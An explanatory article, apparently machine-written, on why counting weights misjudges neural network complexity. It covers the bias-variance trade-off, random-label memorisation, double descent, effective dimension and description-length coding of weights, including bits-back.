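# Measuring the complexity of neural networks by information content instead of parameter count

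## Overfitting, the bias-variance trade-off and the puzzle of large networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. People usually measure a network's complexity by counting its weights, and by that count most modern networks are far too complex for their data. They are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, or at least enough to fit every example exactly. Classical statistics gives reason to expect such a model to do badly on new data, yet large networks mostly do well. One possible explanation is that complexity should be measured by how much information the weights hold rather than by how many there are, since even millions of weights can hold little information. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed this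 idea in 1993, and Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto built a theory on it about 25 years later.

### Training error, test error and overfitting

A neural network computes a function f(x; w), where x is an input (such as an image's pixel values) and w is the list of its weights. The training set D holds n examples, each an input x paired with the correct output y. A loss function measures the network's error on each example as a number. For numerical outputs, the usual choice is the squared error, (y − f(x; w))². The training algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, works out which small change in each weight would lower the total loss, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

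The training error is the average error on the n examples in D. The test error is the average error on new examples from the same source, in practice examples that the trainer held back. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A poor model can have a small gap. For example, a program that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both old and new examples, so its gap is roughly zero.

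Overfitting is the opposite failure, a low training error with a high test error. The standard illustration uses polynomials. *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, fits them to 30 points on part of a cosine curve, with a little random noise added to each, and averages the squared error over ten held-out blocks of points. A straight line (degree 1) cannot follow the curve and has an error of 0.408. A polynomial of degree 4 follows it almost perfectly, with an error of 0.043. At degree 15 the error is 180 million. The standard deviation of that last error across the blocks is three times its mean, as happens when a single block accounts for nearly all of the error. That block is probably at one end of the interval, where the polynomial has to extrapolate. A degree-15 polynomial has only 16 coefficients, fewer than the number of points,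 so a model can overfit badly without being overparameterised.

### The decomposition and the rule of thumb

In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave machine learning the vocabulary it still uses for this. Suppose that y = g(x) + noise, where g is the true function and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a model on each. At a given input x the models will disagree. Let f̄(x) be their average prediction. Then the expected squared error on a new observation at x is

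E[(y − f(x))²] = σ² + (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the error of the average prediction. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. The formula follows from writing y − f as (y − g) + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f), squaring it and taking the average. The cross terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the training set, and f − f̄ averages to zero by definition.

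For example, suppose the true value at some x is 1 and there are two equally likely training sets. A stiff model predicts 0.6 from one and 0.8 from the other. Its average prediction is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.01, for a total of 0.10 before noise. A very flexible model predicts −1 and 3. Its average prediction is 1, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 4.

In 1992, Geman and colleagues described the two extremes for any learning method. A curve that passes through every data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. A fixed function that ignores the data has no variance but probably has high bias. They wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." This leads to the standard rule that as a model becomes more complex, its bias falls and its variance rises, so test error first falls and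 then rises in a U shape.

The trade-off does not follow from the formula that splits error into bias and variance. Neal's master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), which argues that textbooks need correcting, explains that lowering the bias would have to raise the variance if the total error were fixed. The total is not fixed, so both can fall together. The formula also holds as a simple sum only for squared error, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), but people apply the trade-off to classifiers too.

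The bias-variance trade-off can also fail for methods other than neural networks, such as k-nearest neighbours, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of the k training points closest to the new input. The method is most complex at k = 1, where each prediction copies the outcome of a single point. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, simulated it with 100 training points and five input variables. Between k = 10 and k = 1, models with higher bias on new inputs also had higher variance, so there was no trade-off. The textbook intuition comes from testing at the training inputs, where each point is its own nearest neighbour and the bias at k = 1 is zero. At a new input, the nearest neighbour is some distance away, and an average over several neighbours may come closer to the truth than any one of them.

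The evidence that neural networks follow the bias-variance trade-off was shaky from the start. Geman and colleagues expected variance to grow with the number of hidden units (the computing elements between input and output), but in their own experiment on handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the last two-thirds of the range, as Neal reads the graph. They attributed this to incomplete training. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured bias and variance in modern networks of increasing width and found that both can decrease.

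### Networks that could memorise and mostly do not

Practitioners had seen large networks avoid overfitting well before that. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles fitted 21 noisy points from a sine wave. A polynomial of degree 20 swung wildly between the points, but a network with 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, produced a good smooth curve even after training to completion. They traced similar reports back to 1991. They also found that the training algorithm matters, because large networks did overfit when trained with conjugate gradient, a faster method than ordinary gradient descent.

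Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) turned this oddity into a recognised problem with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The random labels have no connection with the pictures, so there is nothing to learn. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by networks trained without any of the usual methods for reducing overfitting. Random guessing would score 10%.

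| Network | Weights | Weights per training image | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 24 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

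All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than usual. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of false ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, which is chance level.

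Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any set of outputs for n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then sets each hidden unit's threshold just below one of the projected points, so the unit outputs zero for every earlier point. The hidden units' outputs then form a triangular table with no zeros on its diagonal, so the remaining n weights can always be solved for exactly. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images that Zhang and colleagues used, 2n + d is 102,352, about a twelfth of the number of weights in the smallest network they trained.

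The Inception network had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points when trained on true labels and 90 points when trained on random ones, although the architecture, weight count and training procedure were the same. Any complexity measure that depends only on those three things therefore has the same value for both runs. If it gives a guaranteed upper bound on the gap, that bound must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, which makes it too loose to explain the 14-point gap on true labels.

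The classical measures are of this sort. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so a network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. With that value, the standard two-class bound that Neal quotes guarantees only that the gap is at most about 370 percentage points. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random plus and minus signs, is close to its maximum of 1 for the same reason. Uniform stability instead measures how much the training algorithm's result can change when one example is swapped for another. Its definition does not refer to the actual labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

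One reply is that a network may be able to represent a vast number of functions while training only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random labels are evidence against this. If training could reach only a simple set of functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels, but the training error went to zero. Explicit regularization does not account for the network's performance either. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and random cropping of the images, the Inception network's test accuracy rose from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the performance was there without them.

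Some other models behave the same way. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. Wilson also shows that a polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly and still give sensible curves on structured data, if the fitting penalises high-order terms more heavily than low-order ones. Such a polynomial has 151 coefficients but hardly uses most of them on simple data, so the number of coefficients is a poor guide to the complexity of the fitted curve.

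### Measuring information

Replacing the parameter count requires a way to measure how much information a set of numbers contains. Information theory measures it by the length of the message needed to send them. If sender and receiver agree in advance on the probability of each outcome, the best code gives an outcome of probability p a code length of −log p. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, equal to 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. An outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a random label from ten equally likely classes takes ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits.

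Entropy is the average code length under the true probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p log p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because the common outcome takes few bits to encode.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra length from using the wrong code: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), where p is the true distribution and q is the one the code assumes. A code built for a fair coin uses 1 bit for each toss of the 90% coin instead of 0.47, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on the order of the distributions, since encoding tosses of a fair coin with the code for the 90% coin wastes 0.74 bits per toss.

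Mutual information, I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x given y), is how many fewer bits it takes on average to describe x once y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. Describing the toss takes 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. This equals the KL divergence above because mutual information is the average KL divergence between what one believes about x after learning y and what one believed before.

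These quantities already appear in ordinary training. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its usual loss, the cross-entropy, is −log of the probability it gave the correct label. The total training loss is therefore a code length, the number of nats needed to send the labels to someone who has the images and the network. Before training, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 nats per image. For 50,000 random labels, that makes about 115,000 nats, or 21 kilobytes. After training on those labels, the loss is close to zero. Nobody can compress random labels, and the images don't help predict them, so the weights must now contain those 21 kilobytes of information.

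The 21 kilobytes of memorised labels are small compared with the small Inception network, whose 1.65 million weights take up 6.6 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format. Spread evenly over the weights, the labels come to a tenth of a bit per weight. The network could need to store even less for true labels, because they follow from regularities that many images share, and the description of a regularity does not have to grow with every new picture of a cat. Information content can therefore differ between the two runs in the table while the number of weights stays the same, as a complexity measure must if it is to explain the random-label experiment.

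In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) propose to remove the apparent conflict between large networks and the bias-variance trade-off by measuring complexity "by the information content, and not the dimensionality, of the weights". They define the information in the weights as the mutual information between the trained weights and the training set. They credit Hinton and van Camp with the original suggestion.

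Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of appeals to the simplicity of a single trained model, because description length depends on the code, and changing the code can make a long description short or a short one long. Wilson replies in effect that theorems link a model's compressibility to its test error under any code chosen before seeing the data. Both points hold. The theorems give only weak guarantees unless the chosen code happens to give the trained network a short description, and no theorem ensures that it will. The proposal to examine is therefore that large networks do not contradict the bias-variance trade-off if complexity is measured by the information content of the weights, under a code fixed before anyone has seen the data, instead of by the number of weights.

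## What the number of parameters does and does not measure

People measure complexity by counting weights because in some models the number of weights determines both the variance and the description length. Large networks violate the assumptions behind those results.

### Where counting works

Least-squares regression predicts y as a weighted sum of d features of the input, with the weights that give the smallest total squared error on the n training examples. If each y contains independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the training set has n independent components. The fitted predictions keep d of these components and remove the rest. Their variance, averaged over the training inputs, is therefore dσ²/n, a textbook result that Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar recall in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). With 1,000 examples, ten features give a variance of 1% of the noise variance,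 and 500 features give 50%. Each added feature raises the variance but usually lowers the bias, so test error traces a U as d grows.

The variance is higher at new inputs. If the features are independent and normally distributed, it is dσ²/(n − d − 1), which is close to dσ²/n when n is much larger than d but grows without limit as d approaches n.

The count also sets the description length. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours the model with the lowest value of

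−log p(D | ŵ) + (d/2) log n

where ŵ stands for the best-fitting weights. (The usual definition is twice this.) The first term is the number of nats it takes to send the training outputs using the fitted model, and the second is roughly the number it takes to send the weights. The data determine each weight only to within about 1/√n of its natural scale, so finer digits would be a waste. Picking one of roughly √n distinguishable values takes log √n, or ½ log n, nats.

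A formula in Maddox, Benton and Wilson's *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) leads to the same term. The probability that a model assigns to the data, averaged over its prior, is approximately

p(D | ŵ) × p(ŵ) × det(H/2π)^(−1/2)

Here p(ŵ) is the prior density at the fitted weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around ŵ. The total loss is a sum over n examples, so its curvature grows in proportion to n. If this holds in all d directions, the determinant of H grows as n to the power d, and minus the logarithm of the expression contains the term (d/2) log n.

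This derivation assumes that distinct weights give distinct functions. Otherwise the loss is flat in some direction, and its curvature there stays at zero however many examples are added. The derivation also assumes that n is much larger than d, so that the data determine every weight. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) gives similar conditions for a different measure of how many parameters are active. That measure is of order d when n is large and the Fisher information matrix has no flat directions. This matrix describes how much each change of the weights alters the model's predicted probabilities.

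The BIC can be misleading when these conditions don't hold, as with the small Inception network from the random-label experiment. With 50,000 images, ½ log n is 5.4 nats, so the BIC penalty for the network's 1.65 million weights is 8.9 million nats. Encoding all the labels by random guessing takes only 115,000 nats. By this criterion, random guessing is far better than the network, even though the network classifies 86% of new images correctly.

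### One weight that holds a whole dataset

The count can also be much too low. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, describes a model with a single weight α that can reproduce any dataset:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

The input x = 0, 1, 2, … is the position of a value in the dataset, and τ is the number of bits of precision for each value.

The trick is easier to see without the sine. Take the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, which in binary are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.11. Joining their digits gives a single number, 0.100111, which is 0.609375 in decimal. Its first two binary digits are the first value. Multiplying the number by 4 shifts its digits two places to the left, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.0111, which begins with the second value. Doing this again leaves 0.11, the third value. The sine formula performs the same shift smoothly, because doubling an angle measured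 in turns and dropping the whole turns also shifts its binary digits one place to the left.

Boué chooses values of α that produce drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". Fitting 1,000 points at 8 bits each takes an α with about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. The weight holds as much information as the data, so the model has compressed nothing, and it cannot predict the next point. The BIC would count this weight as about 5 bits because it assumes that a precision of 1/√n is enough, which is far too coarse here because the predictions depend on the last digits of α.

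The VC dimension, unlike the parameter count, is large in this case. With τ = 1 the formula can label any number of inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite even though it has only one weight. But like the parameter count, the VC dimension describes everything a model could represent, regardless of which function training selects. Wilson makes this objection to Rademacher complexity too, and argues that such measures wrongly suggest shrinking the class of models when preferring its simpler members would be enough.

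Wilson compares ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a degree-15 polynomial that has the same kind of penalty on high-order terms as the degree-150 one. Over 100 fits at each of several training-set sizes, on three problems of different complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two every time. The penalty excludes no polynomial, so if the sign of the polynomial served as a classifier, the VC dimension would be 16 with or without it.

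### Redundant weights and exact fits

The usual problem with counting a network's parameters is that it has more weights than its function needs. Maddox and colleagues mention an extreme case, a model whose prediction is just the sum of its weights. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the BIC penalty is 5.4 million nats, but the data determine only the sum, and the penalty for a single number is about 5.4 nats. Ordinary networks have milder redundancy. Many use hidden units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and doubling every weight into such a unit while halving every weight out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. For models with such redundancy, a smaller number, the learning coefficient, replaces the d/2 that multiplies log n in the BIC formula.

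A shortage of data also leaves weights undetermined. Suppose a regression with two weights has one training example, with features (1, 1) and output 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits it exactly, including (1, 1) and (101, −99). The minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, is (1, 1). For a new input with features (1, −1), it predicts 0, while the weights (101, −99) predict 200. Both models have two weights and zero training error, so we can't tell which is the sensible one from the parameter count or the training error.

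Curth and colleagues proved that a minimum-norm fit with d > n features makes the same predictions as an ordinary regression on n features. Those n features are combinations of the original ones, computed from the inputs without using the outputs. The number of fitted quantities therefore stops growing at n. Maddox and colleagues proved a Bayesian counterpart for linear models. When d exceeds n, the data do not change the uncertainty in d − n directions of weight space.

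### Double descent

These exact fits produce an error curve that seems to contradict the U shape. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues computed varying numbers of random wave-like features from 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They fitted the digit classes by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution wherever many solutions existed. As the number of features grew, test error first fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model fit the training data exactly and had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, followed a similar curve, with the threshold for an exact fit near 40,000 weights (4,000 examples times ten outputs), or about 50 hidden units.

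Linear regression with independent, normally distributed features shows why there is a peak when the number of features d is close to the number of examples n. The variance due to noise is dσ²/(n − d − 1) below d = n, and nσ²/(d − n − 1) for minimum-norm fits above it. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.11 at 100 features, 110 at 990, 111 at 1,010 and 0.11 again at 10,000. Near d = n, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions of feature space. An exact fit divides by those small variations, so a little noise produces very large weights. With many more features, the inputs vary enough in all n directions that the fit uses. Belkin and colleagues saw the same effect when they fitted ten points with random features: the size of the weight vector, after scaling for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

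Double descent does not require a neural network. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it back to work on minimum-norm classifiers in 1989, and Wilson reproduces it with a linear model and concludes that it was never a mystery specific to deep learning. These linear examples don't establish that networks show a second descent for the same reason, because a network learns its features during training, while a linear model's features are fixed. Neal adds that double-descent papers plot only test error, which does not separate bias from variance. Measuring the two in networks is a further step.

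Curth and colleagues object to the horizontal axis in plots of double descent. Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent in decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average training output in each leaf. They plotted test error against the total number of leaves. Because a single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, they increased the total further by averaging more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves per tree increased. With the number of leaves per tree fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. The peak appeared where the original experiment switched from enlarging one tree to adding others, and switching earlier could move or remove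 it.

In linear regression with the minimum-norm solution, the effect of adding a feature changes when the number of features d reaches the number of training examples n. Below n, each new feature adds one more quantity to fit. Above n, the regression still fits n quantities, and extra features only improve the n combinations of features it uses. By alternating between these two ways of adding features, Curth and colleagues produced a test error curve with several peaks, including some well away from d = n.

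They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Regressions, trees and averages of trees all predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs, Σ sᵢ(x) yᵢ. For any set of m inputs, the effective number is

p = (n/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)²

where j runs over the inputs and i over the training examples. For ordinary regression, measured at the training inputs, p equals d. For k-nearest neighbours each of k training points has weight 1/k, so p = n/k. The example with normally distributed features gives p ≈ 111 at new inputs for both 100 and 10,000 features, although one model has 100 times as many weights.

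The value of p depends on whether we measure it at training or test inputs. At the training inputs, a regression that fits the data exactly gives each example a weight of 1 on its own output and 0 on all others, so p stays at n however many features it has. At test inputs, p rises as features are added up to the threshold, then falls. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p at test inputs, the second descent moved back toward smaller p, and the curves for trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and regression all became roughly U-shaped.

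This is not too surprising, because if the sᵢ are fixed, the variance at the chosen inputs is exactly pσ²/n. So p is proportional to the variance, and the redrawn plot is close to a plot of error against variance. The result is still useful because p can be computed without test labels. Among boosted trees that all fitted the training data exactly, Curth and colleagues found that those with lower p had lower test error. For trees, the weights sᵢ depend on the training outputs, so the link to variance is only approximate. Curth and colleagues left neural networks as an open question.

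### Counting the directions that the data determine

For networks, Maddox and colleagues use an older measure, which David MacKay applied to Bayesian networks in 1992. The effective dimension is

N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, that is, the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. The constant z > 0 sets how much curvature counts as large. A direction with λ much larger than z adds nearly 1, and a direction with λ much smaller than z adds nearly 0. Eigenvalues of 1,000, 50, 1 and 0.01 with z = 1 give 1.00 + 0.98 + 0.50 + 0.01, so four weights count as about 2.5. In Bayesian linear regression each term has an exact meaning. With the loss scaled by the noise variance, the prior variance of a weight is 1/z and its variance after seeing the data is 1/(λ + z), so λ/(λ + z) is the fraction of the prior variance that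 the data have removed.

The model that sums its weights has curvature in only one direction, so its N_eff is close to 1 for any number of weights. Maddox and colleagues found something similar in a classifier with 2,181 weights, trained on 1,000 points in a two-dimensional spiral. The loss looked flat across the 2,000 least determined directions. Moving the weights by half the length of the weight vector within the 500 flattest directions left every point's label unchanged. A movement about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions visibly changed the classifier.

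Effective dimension was tested on double descent by training ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer image network, at many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, wider ones had lower effective dimension and lower test loss, and the correlation between effective dimension and test loss was 0.94. Depth mattered separately from the parameter count. Wide, shallow convolutional networks that fitted the training data tended to have higher effective dimension and test loss than deeper ones.

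There are several reasons for caution about this comparison. It works only among networks that already fit the training data, since a network that has learned nothing can also have a flat loss. The Hessian also depends on how the network is parameterised, so the doubling and halving of weights described above changes the curvature without changing the function. For the ResNets, Maddox and colleagues calculated only 100 eigenvalues, so their estimate of effective dimension could not exceed 100. Another measure also did about as well. The logarithm of the path-norm, which adds up the sizes of the weights along every route through the network, had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss and 0.98 with test error, compared with 0.92 between effective dimension and test error. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimension partly because it offers a reason why a network should generalise, which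 a correlation alone does not provide.

The measure also has trouble in the simplest case, regression without a penalty. Curth and colleagues point out that as z tends to zero, N_eff becomes the smaller of n and d, so it stays at n throughout the second descent. Fixing z at a positive value isn't enough to make N_eff fall, because adding a feature to a linear model never lowers the eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues plot a fall in effective dimension for a linear model, but that fall must come from a change in the scale of the features or of z as the model grows.

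### The count as a ceiling on storage

The number of weights limits how much information a network can hold. Boué's model avoids this limit only because α can have any number of digits. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so d weights can hold at most 16d or 32d bits. Training stores less than this maximum.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so if a trained model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference is information that its weights hold about that sequence. They added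 up these savings for datasets of increasing size. The total rose, then levelled off at a value they took as the model's capacity.

"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" reports that language models trained on random sequences stored about 3.6 bits per weight, with total capacity growing almost in proportion to the number of weights. The largest model listed, with 6.9 million weights, stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

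Other measurements give different constants. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of small transformers (most language models are transformers) and found 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing language model, and found 2.00 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its figure is probably an underestimate, since the largest dataset gave the highest reading. The constant evidently depends on the architecture, the data and the length of training, but it has stayed between about 1 and 4 bits.

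Large language models can store only a small fraction of their training data. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000. It isn't overparameterised, and it has to rely on patterns that many texts share. In smaller models trained on real text, Morris and colleagues found that test loss got worse as the size of the dataset in bits approached the model's capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. This puts the double-descent threshold where the dataset's size in bits equals the model's capacity, instead of where the number of examples equals the number of weights.

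Image classifiers usually store far less information than their weights could hold. If the small Inception network could store 3.5 bits per weight, its capacity would be 5.8 million bits, and the random labels it memorised would fill about 3% of that. Finding out how much capacity a network uses when the labels are true requires a way to measure the description length of its trained weights.

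## Counting the bits needed to describe a network's weights

Counting the bits needed to describe a set of weights requires specifying a sender, a receiver and a message. In the usual set-up, the sender and receiver both have the training inputs, for example 50,000 images. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible.

### A message in two parts

The sender can train a network on the labels, send its weights, and then send the labels encoded with the network's predicted probabilities. If the weights take L(w) nats, the whole message takes

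L(w) − log p(labels | inputs, w)

A two-part code describes the network's weights and then the training labels given those weights. The length of the second part is the total training loss. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one with the shortest total message. Without a network, the CIFAR-10 training labels take 115,000 nats, or about 166,000 bits. A network that predicts every label correctly and with certainty therefore shortens the message if its weights take 100,000 bits, but not if they take 200,000.

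*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kraft's inequality, under which the sum of 2^(−length in bits) over all possible messages is at most 1 for any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity. So at most 1,024 sets of weights can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer under any such code. The guarantees on test error for compressible networks depend on this limit. The inequality also makes codes and priors interchangeable, since a prior p(w) defines a code with L(w) = −log p(w), and a code defines a prior in the same way.

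### Codes for exact weights

The simplest code sends each weight in its usual 32-bit format. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that a million weights then take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels. By that measure, no large image classifier compresses the labels. But any valid code gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, and this code is inefficient.

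Weights can be coded in fewer bits than their storage format uses because they are not spread evenly over the values the format allows. For language models stored at 16 bits per weight, lossless codes need about 11. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) breaks a similar figure down into about 1 bit for the sign, 2 to 3 for the exponent (stored in 8) and 6 to 7 for the remaining digits, which are close to random.

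Getting far below 11 bits per weight requires rounding the weights (quantisation). In *LazyWeights*, Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) rounded the weights of the language model Mistral-7B to a few levels and gave the most common levels the shortest codewords, reducing the description to 3.89 bits per weight. This saves about 50 billion bits over 7 billion weights compared with 11 bits per weight. The rounding raised the loss on a test text by at most 0.05 bits per token. If the loss on the training text rises by the same amount, the rounded weights give a shorter total message for any text of up to about a trillion tokens.

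Pruning removes weights altogether. Deep Compression, a 2016 method, prunes small weights, retrains the rest, makes them share a few values and encodes the result. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) reports that Deep Compression shrank LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, from 1,720 to 44 kilobytes, while test error rose from 0.7% to 0.8%. Even after compression, a network's weights often take more bits to describe than the labels. Blier and Ollivier calculated that a compressed CIFAR-10 network with 93.3% test accuracy still took more than 14 million bits, 83 times as many as the labels.

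### Noisy weights

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, explained what was wasteful about such codes. Suppose the sender rounds every weight to a multiple of some small tolerance t and encodes it with a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A weight w then takes

−log t + log(σ√(2π)) + w²/(2σ²) nats

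Only the last term depends on the weight, so minimising the total message means minimising the training loss plus a penalty on the sum of squared weights. This is ordinary weight decay, which can therefore be seen as a crude form of MDL. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, as the best model grows more complex, weight decay comes to give nearly the shortest possible two-part message if its coefficient grows with the logarithm of the message's length. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

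This code uses the same t for every weight, but some weights need many digits, while others could change a lot without affecting the predictions. Hinton and van Camp called sending the second kind precisely "a terrible waste of bits". They replaced each weight with its own Gaussian distribution q and trained the mean and variance. The loss becomes an average over weights drawn from q, so noise on a weight increases the number of bits needed to describe the labels only if the weight is important.

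A random weight seems more expensive to send than a fixed one, but most of the cost comes back. This is the bits-back argument:

1. The sender trains the network, which gives a distribution q for each weight, and draws a precise value w from it. Making the draw uses up random bits. These can come from some other file that the sender also wants to deliver, as long as they look random.
2. The sender transmits w with the code based on the prior p, which takes −log t − log p(w) nats.
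3. The sender transmits the labels, encoded with the network's predictions at w.
4. The receiver decodes w and then the labels. The receiver now has the whole training set, can run the same training algorithm, and so obtains the same q.
5. Knowing both q and w, the receiver works out which random bits led to that choice, and recovers −log t − log q(w) nats of the other file.

The recovered nats carried other information, so they don't count towards the network's description length. Subtracting them cancels the tolerance t and leaves log q(w) − log p(w), whose average over q is KL(q‖p). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the scheme to a 1990 paper by Chris Wallace and credit Hinton and van Camp with the name. They also note that the sender can therefore make t as fine as desired without increasing the description length.

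### The cost of one weight

Let the prior be a Gaussian with mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ, and let q have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the two log densities is

log q(w) − log p(w) = log(σₚ/σ) − (w − μ)²/(2σ²) + (w − μₚ)²/(2σₚ²)

Averaged over q, (w − μ)² is σ², and (w − μₚ)² is σ² + (μ − μₚ)². This gives

KL(q‖p) = log(σₚ/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μₚ)²]/(2σₚ²) − ½

The first term increases with precision, and the second depends mostly on the weight's distance from the prior mean. The table gives the description lengths, in nats, of three weights under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a tolerance t of 0.0001.

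| Weight | Mean and standard deviation of q | Sent | Recovered | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned down by the data | 1.5 ± 0.01 | 11.25 | 6.02 | 5.23 |
| Loosely determined | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 10.38 | 9.94 | 0.44 |
| Left at its prior | 0 ± 1 | 10.63 | 10.63 | 0 |

Describing the first weight takes 7.5 bits instead of 32. Describing the third takes none, because the receiver recovers as many bits as the sender used. A network with a thousand weights of the first kind and a million of the third takes 5,230 nats (about 7,500 bits) to describe, the same as it would without those million weights.

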